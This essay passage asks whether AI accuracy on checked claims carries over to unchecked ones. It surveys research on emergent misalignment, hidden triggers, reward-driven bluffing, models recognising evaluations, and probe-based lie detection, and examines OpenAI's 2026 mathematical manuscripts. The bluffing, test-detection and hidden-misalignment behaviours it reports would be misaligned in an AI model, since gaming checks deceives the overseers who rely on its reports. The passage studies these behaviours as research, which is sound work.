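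Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked about other subjects, including cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. In other runs they trained models to flatter users. Another language model judged how often each answer showed the trained behaviour. The two rates, in the training subject and in another subject, fell close to a straight line:

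Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. If α is 0 and β is 1, the behaviour is as common in the other subject as in the training subject, as it would be if the model had learned a fully general rule. If β is 0, the rate in the other subject stays the same however much of the behaviour the model learns in the training subject.

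Flattery came close to the fully general case. Unsafe advice usually fell between the two, and the slope depended on which parts of the network the researchers trained. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, moved models along the same line without changing its slope much.

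Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. It accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% in unsafe advice. There were exceptions, including one model with a slope of only 0.16 for a pair of subjects on which the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A network can therefore learn a rule that is neither completely general nor completely restricted, and researchers can measure how far it spreads.

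It is less clear why the general change should be easier to learn. The narrow rule has to include a condition about the subject, so a preference for simple rules would favour the general rule.

Pretraining may matter as well as simplicity. If a model has already learned from human writing that certain kinds of bad behaviour go together, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen one existing pattern. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The paper conjectures that the patterns the spread of misalignment depends on can suddenly break or recover during pretraining.

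*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the change is also fragile and depends on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

A learned behaviour can stay limited to certain contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models whose prompts opened with a particular piece of text, and compared the resulting internal state with the model's default one. The further apart the two states were, the less the learned behaviour spread. When the researchers first brought the states closer together, behaviour learned in later training spread more widely. Jan Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies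 for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden, so that the bad behaviour returns when a prompt has certain features, called *contextual triggers*. If graded questions look different enough from the questions people ask in earnest, what a model learns from grading could apply only to graded questions.

In late 2025, Betley's group published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which describes further ways narrow data can corrupt a model. In *subliminal learning*, another surprising case, a model picks up a second model's behaviour from number sequences the second model wrote. Good behaviour can spread too. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training for truthfulness improved accuracy on subjects not used in training.

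### Willingness and knowledge

Even if networks prefer general rules, a model trained to be accurate on checkable questions may not be accurate everywhere. A bad disposition such as carelessness can spread from cooking to medicine without any information about medicine, but the model needs medical facts to be accurate about medicine.

We can separate the two parts. Let k be the probability that a model has the information needed to answer a question, h the probability that it answers correctly if it does, and g the probability that it answers correctly if it doesn't. Then

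P(correct) = k × h + (1 − k) × g

Suppose training has made the model equally willing to use what it knows on every subject, so that h is always 0.98. If g is 0.01 and k is 0.95 for questions about well-documented history, the model answers about 93% of those questions correctly. For the birds over Paris, k is practically zero, so the model is right about 1% of the time, even though it is just as honest about them as about history.

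The results on narrow training are evidence about h. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, supports this reading. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The paper then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern, taken from the original model, to its internal activity as it answered. This raised its honesty score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than before the fine-tuning. Steering doesn't teach a model any facts, so the fine-tuning must have largely changed how the model answered, not what it knew.

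Restricted accuracy can therefore arise because a model has information about some uncheckable matter but fails to report it, or because it has no information to report. A general disposition to be truthful would remove the first problem but not the second, though it could help with the second if it led the model to say that it didn't know.

### Factual accuracy after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check, so it could improve or damage factual accuracy on other questions. The results so far depend mostly on what the check rewards.

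*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared rewards for a model that writes long answers. When another language model scored the answers for general quality, the rate of made-up content rose to 65.4%. The paper suggests that rewarding style and obedience to instructions can conflict with factual accuracy. The rate fell when the researchers instead checked each answer against retrieved documents and gave no reward if any part of the answer was wrong. This reward also lowered the error rate on short factual questions and largely preserved the model's other skills.

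Rewarding correct facts can also help a model use knowledge it already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to factual recall. Models learned to reliably produce facts they knew but had rarely produced, because training reinforced the rare correct answers. This worked only if the model already got the answer right sometimes. It added no new knowledge, so in the equation above it raised h and left k unchanged. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to question their own answers before finalizing them. Training on one collection of factual questions reduced false answers on other collections, though all of them contained questions of a kind that people can check.

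Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case where a checker can confirm one verdict but not the other. A model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it calls the program buggy, it must give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. No set of tests can prove that a program is correct, so the model gets a fixed reward b whenever it calls a program correct. It gets a reward r, which may be larger or smaller than b, whenever it gives an input that reveals a bug. The model can therefore always get b by bluffing that a buggy program is correct.

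Let p be the probability that the model's attempt to find a bug succeeds. An attempt earns p × r on average and a bluff earns b, so one would expect honesty to survive if

p × r / b > 1

Suppose the model finds a working input 70% of the time and both rewards are 1. The ratio is then 0.7, and training pushes the model towards calling every program correct. If r is 2, the ratio is 1.4 and honest answers earn a higher reward.

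The experiments used programming, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked verdict was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Some runs just below 1 also stayed honest, because practice made the model better at finding valid answers before bluffing took over. In one set of runs on logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the model was still honest on 20–47% of the relevant cases at the end. When the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, it was honest on at most 0.2%. Rewarding honest verdicts too much caused the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 3, both programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

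In the simpler version of the logic puzzles, reinforcement learning had taught a model to bluff, making its answers unreliable on the verdict that the checker couldn't confirm, but the researchers could still read the right verdict from its internal activity. This is restricted accuracy of the first kind, caused here by the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unchecked verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how often real training does this.

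These studies mostly test models on the same kind of answer that was rewarded in training. They are therefore weak evidence about whether training on mathematics and programming makes a general-purpose model more or less accurate on other subjects, such as history. Such training could improve accuracy by helping the model use what it knows, or reduce it by encouraging the model to always give an answer, as can happen when wrong guesses aren't penalized.

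### Answers that somebody already has

Researchers can score a model only on questions whose right answers they have. Hase and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could settle, such as unsolved scientific ones. Burns and colleagues note that people won't have correct answers for tasks that only superhuman models can do.

Suppose thirty experiments have all found that training a model on graded questions makes it more accurate on ungraded ones. Inferring that it also becomes more accurate on uncheckable questions repeats the original inference, with experiments in place of claims. The thirty results are equally probable whether accuracy carries over to all ungraded questions or only to those that somebody can answer, so they don't change the odds between the two hypotheses. A further experiment on how well such findings generalise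 would have the same limitation, because it would also need answers to score.

The experiments can still rule out some hypotheses. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.6 to a model being accurate everywhere, 0.2 to it being accurate only on checkable questions, and 0.2 to it being accurate only on the kinds of question that people graded. Accuracy is again 99% where the model is accurate and 50% elsewhere. An uncheckable yes-or-no answer then has a 0.794 probability of being right. If tests on held-back answers rule out the third hypothesis, this rises to about 0.868. The odds between the first two stay at 3 to 1, and no experiment of this kind can change them.

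Questions with held-back answers may also be easier for a model than uncheckable ones, because the model may have read the answers during pretraining. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could confirm that their test questions were absent from the models' training text. Burns and colleagues raise a broader problem, which is that their models had learned from text in which people did the same tasks well. Hase and colleagues recommend tests that are private or written after the model's training text was collected. Such tests would deal with leaked answers, but their questions would still be checkable.

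Correct answers can also influence the choice of method. Burns and colleagues recovered more of the gap when they stopped training at the point where the student was most accurate. On the language tasks, this added about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They call it cheating because finding that point requires the correct answers. They also scored their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Someone who trains a model on questions that nobody can answer has no correct answers to help decide when to stop or which method to use.

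Kitcher's defence of the telescope required it to be accurate right up to the boundary of what people could check. In some of the tests described here, carry-over faded before that boundary. For example, third-grade science examples helped less on college questions than eighth-grade ones did. A model might do better if its training questions were closer to the boundary, but the tests still wouldn't cover questions beyond it.

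Mukherjee and colleagues' line shows the same limit. Once researchers have drawn it for two subjects, they can predict a new model's behavior in one from its behavior in the other. But drawing it requires measurements of earlier models in both subjects, and nobody can measure how often a model is right about claims that can't be checked.

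## What evidence could tell the hypotheses apart?

Ordinary checking can't distinguish a source that is accurate throughout from one that is accurate only on the claims that get checked. The second kind of source might be careful only when it expects a check, make something up whenever it lacks the facts, or have the right answer but report a different one. Some of these failures leave traces that people can look for without knowing how many birds were over Paris.

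### Audits that nobody can predict

The bookkeeper with sixty branches could be careful at forty and careless at twenty only because he knew which forty the auditors visit. Suppose the auditors instead wait until he has handed in all sixty sets of accounts, then draw ten branches by lot. If he has falsified six sets, there is about a 32% chance that the draw misses all of them. If he does this three years running, the chance that the draws miss every falsified set is about 3%.

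More generally, a source that is wrong on a fraction e of the claims in the draw passes n random audits with probability

(1 − e)^n

A source that is wrong on 5% of auditable claims has about a 4.6% chance of passing 60 audits. If it is wrong on only 1%, it passes 60 audits more than half the time, and it takes 299 audits to bring its chance of passing below 5%.

Random audits can rule out the hypothesis that a source is accurate only where it expects a check, provided the source can't guess which claims the auditors will draw. An AI system might guess from how a question looks. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that the best model they tried ranked a test transcript as more test-like than an ordinary one about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. Auditors can avoid this problem by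 drawing from answers the model has already given to real users, since those questions weren't tests when the model answered them.

The draw cannot rule out the other versions of restricted accuracy, because it contains only claims that somebody can check. A claim about the birds over Paris would never come up. A source that is accurate where documents exist and guesses elsewhere will pass every audit of documented matters, and it doesn't need to predict what the auditors will check or deceive anyone to do so.

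Auditors can sometimes move the boundary between checkable and uncheckable claims. Suppose a government unexpectedly unseals an archive after a source has answered questions about its contents. Like the monk's count in the attic, the archive tests the hypothesis that the source is accurate only where its makers could have foreseen a check. It provides much weaker evidence about the source's accuracy on matters that nobody ever recorded, because the archive's contents were already on paper and the source may have learned them from related papers.

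### Answers that have to fit together

When we can't check a source's claim against the facts, we can still check it against the source's other claims. Suppose we ask whether there were more than ten thousand birds over Paris at noon on 1 June 1400, whether it was raining there at the time, and whether both were true. A source that flips a coin for each answer can produce eight equally likely patterns, and four of them are consistent, because the third answer has to be yes exactly when the first two are both yes. The source therefore has a 1/2 chance of being consistent on one such set of three questions, and a 1/1,024 chance on ten separate sets.

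A source that is right 99% of the time is consistent on at least 97% of triples. Its probability of being consistent on all ten is therefore at least 0.74, more than 750 times the coin-flipper's. In the earlier worked example, uniform accuracy was four times as probable as restricted accuracy after checking. Ten consistent triples about uncheckable matters would raise those odds to more than 3,000 to 1.

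This helps, but only if the uncheckable answers are independent coin flips. A source can make up one number, say 14,000, and answer every question about the birds from it. Its answers are just as arbitrary, but they never conflict, so it passes the test slightly more often than an accurate source that makes mistakes 1% of the time. The randomised reporter that the Alignment Research Center described, which picks a possible world at random and answers as if it were real, would also pass. So would a check-passing source, once checkers start looking for contradictions.

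Testers can make the test harder by asking each question in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answers. A number it picked afresh each time would then vary. If the answers still agree, something stable in the model produces them, though this could be knowledge or just a habit of giving typical-looking numbers. Disagreement is more informative, since two contradictory answers can't both be right.

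### Probes of a model's internal activity

A model may also have the right answer and fail to report it. Researchers look for such cases with a *probe*, a simple formula that they fit to the model's internal activity. They write the activity while the model processes a statement as a list of numbers x, then look for weights w and a constant b such that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones.

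In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then fitted probes to the models' internal activations on prompts where the models were truthful, and tested the probes on prompts with "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones used to fit the probe. So these models often still represented the right answer internally when they gave a wrong one.

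That method needs statements whose truth the researchers already know. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by turning the consistency test inwards. They took each yes-or-no question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, made this quantity small:

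(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Truth satisfies both conditions, so the hope was that the search would find it.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the probe's training conditions too. Suppose half the questions end with the added word "banana". A probe that gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every banana question, and the reverse for the others, gets a perfect score regardless of the right answers. In their experiments, the probes picked up whatever stood out most in the model's activity, such as an added word or the stated opinion of a character in the prompt, instead of the answer.

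Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that supervised probes fitted to ordinary statements did badly on simple negations. A probe that tracked truth should have classified sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe may track a property that true statements usually have, such as being commonly believed.

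A probe's good record on checkable claims therefore raises the same question as the model's. On the statements that researchers use to fit a probe, "true", "commonly believed" and "acceptable to a checker" mostly coincide, so the probe's record fits all three. Levinstein and Herrmann knew which negations were true, so they could see that the probes got them wrong. If a probe goes wrong in the same way on claims about the birds over Paris, nobody will notice.

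Later results have improved the record without changing this. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes that caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers while flagging about 1% of ordinary chat responses, but still considered them inadequate as a robust defence. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of lie detector and found that they systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially where a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone that the model had lied. Those cases are the closest to an uncheckable claim. Bottman and Oblomkov read the right verdict from a model that had learned to bluff, but they also used puzzles whose answers they had.

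A probe is most useful for testing whether a model knows more than it reports, but it can't help when there is no such knowledge to find. Researchers could get further by tracing how the model arrives at an answer. If the same internal calculation produced its answers about both the recorded eclipses and an unrecorded one, that would be the sort of positive reason Magnus asks for, based on the model's mechanism instead of more correct labels.

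### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. They fall into 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Many manuscripts come with a second proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have one. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

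Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure as 42% at the end of November. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI accepts that some unformalised results could be flawed.

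The strict form of restricted accuracy gives no reason to doubt the 216, because anyone with enough time and skill could check them, just as anyone could open the remaining invoices. The doubt here is instead whether accuracy on results that have passed a mechanical check extends to results that haven't.

### What the formal proofs are a sample of

The auditor who opens fifty invoices picks them without knowing which are accurate. Nobody can pick theorems for formal proof that way and be sure of succeeding, because a false theorem has no valid proof. Suppose OpenAI tried to formalise everything and 42% of the attempts worked. Every false result would then be among the rest. If a is the share of all main results that are right and f is the share with formal proofs, the share that is right among the remainder is

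(a − f) / (1 − f)

| Share of all main results that are right | Share right among the 58% without formal proofs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 91% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 80% | 66% |

The perfect record of the formalised results does nothing to fix a, beyond showing that it is at least 42%.

Suppose OpenAI had instead drawn the 156 results by lot, as in the random audit described above, and every attempt to formalise them had succeeded. If 19 of the 372 results (about 5%) were false, all 156 attempts could succeed only if the draw missed every false one. The probability of that is about 1 in 43,000, so the audit would be strong evidence about the other 216. The same 156 formal proofs can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many attempts failed and why OpenAI chose those results.

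A theorem may be true even if an attempt to formalise its proof has failed or nobody has made one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Results in fields with good Lean libraries are easier to formalise, whether or not the model is better at those fields.

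The formalised results also seem to differ from the others in what they depend on. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous. Nineteen carried a label saying that the main result had a Lean proof, though Xie inspected only part of the proof for two of them and didn't run any of the code. None of the nineteen main results relies on another OpenAI manuscript for more than elementary lemmas. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which claims that no procedure can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, has no formal proof. It relies on another unformalised OpenAI manuscript, which in turn draws on an unrefereed preprint from August 2026. Projecting the success of the nineteen onto this manuscript would ignore a difference that plainly matters.

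The fields differ too. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the number theory manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof.

The three counterfactual questions have mixed answers. Most results followed one fixed procedure, so the model probably had no sign of which ones would later get a formal proof, and a manuscript would have come out the same if nobody had formalised it. This answers the *no check* question and, less certainly, the *no expected check* question. The *no possible check* question is harder to answer. If OpenAI trained the model on mathematics that a program could grade, the model may have become most reliable in fields where such grading is easy, which may also be the fields where formal proofs are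 easy. Only someone who knew how OpenAI trained the model could settle this.

### Four thousand problems

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

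His request matters for the arithmetic. Suppose the model offered a proof for every problem, 300 of the proofs were sound, and a reviewer passed 95% of sound proofs and 5% of unsound ones. With 4,000 problems, 285 sound proofs and 185 unsound ones would pass. With 400 problems, 285 sound proofs and 5 unsound ones would pass. These numbers are invented, and the model may well have reported failure on most of the problems it couldn't solve. But a reader who sees only the published manuscripts can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

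*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models more directly, on randomly sampled conjectures. Some of the models' counterexamples were suspiciously simple, such as a ring of five points joined by lines. According to the paper, the model had probably refuted some of these conjectures as written but not as intended.

### What a formal proof establishes

A Lean proof can have a similar fault, because the formal statement may not express what the mathematicians meant. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people had formalised and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by October 2026. Xie judged that most of the formal statements he could compare matched the theorems, but he did so by reading them.

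Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true, but the formal proof was no evidence that the written argument was sound.

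Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had released this proof in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

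The record of the formalised manuscripts shows that the model's theorems were true, but not that its written arguments were correct. This limits what anyone can project from that record to the unformalised manuscripts, where readers have only the written arguments.

Other evidence suggests that the theorems are more reliable than their proofs. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran OSVerify, an AI system they built to look for mistakes in proofs, on eleven OpenAI preprints. In each one it found a mistake that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions held after the proofs were revised. Eleven preprints on famous problems are a poor sample of the whole release, but they suggest that a reader should expect an unformalised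 manuscript to contain a mistake, and shouldn't take that as proof that the theorem is false.

### The errors so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after publishing them. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the sign error in its own audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

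Within a day, people had found errors in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%. That figure may be too low, because many of the manuscripts are long and hard to read, and few errors will be reported in an argument that nobody can follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that an experienced mathematician found one manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight into the bin.

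An AI reviewer's approval may be weak evidence that a proof is sound. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a case in which a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture from 2022, and another OpenAI system reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Someone who keeps revising until a reviewer stops objecting will end up with either a sound proof or one whose errors that reviewer can't detect, so the process can drift towards passing checks without anyone intending it.

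Nie and colleagues also found that asking the same reviewer more times stops helping after a while. Their own system divides a proof into smaller and smaller pieces, proposes possible errors in each, and judges every proposed error separately. On research-level problems with known answers, using deliberately weak models, it rejected about 60% of invalid proofs and no more than 5% of valid ones. Passing such a review therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by about 2.4. That is useful for deciding which proofs to read first, but far too little to replace a formal proof. Stronger models would presumably raise this factor.

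### Claims that a formal proof leaves open

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, reports that the model formalised all ten of its arguments in Lean, so the question of unformalised results didn't arise. But the company also made claims that Lean can't check, including that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation. The statements Lean had checked held up better than the company's claim about past progress, though that claim didn't necessarily come from the model. Xie found the same pattern in the October manuscripts, several of which rediscover earlier work without citing it.

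Sometimes the only thing stopping people from checking a claim is that someone is withholding the evidence. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. For now, everyone else has only the model's record and the company's word to go on. If OpenAI published the proof, the result would still be unchecked, but other people could check it.

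That option makes mathematics a much easier case than the birds. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs to the October collection, and mathematicians will keep reading the rest. Each of the 216 results may eventually gain a formal proof, a correction or a refutation, and the proportions will show how well the model's accuracy extended beyond the results released with formal proofs. A better test would be for OpenAI or its critics to pick a few dozen of the results at random now and report every attempt to formalise them, including failed ones.
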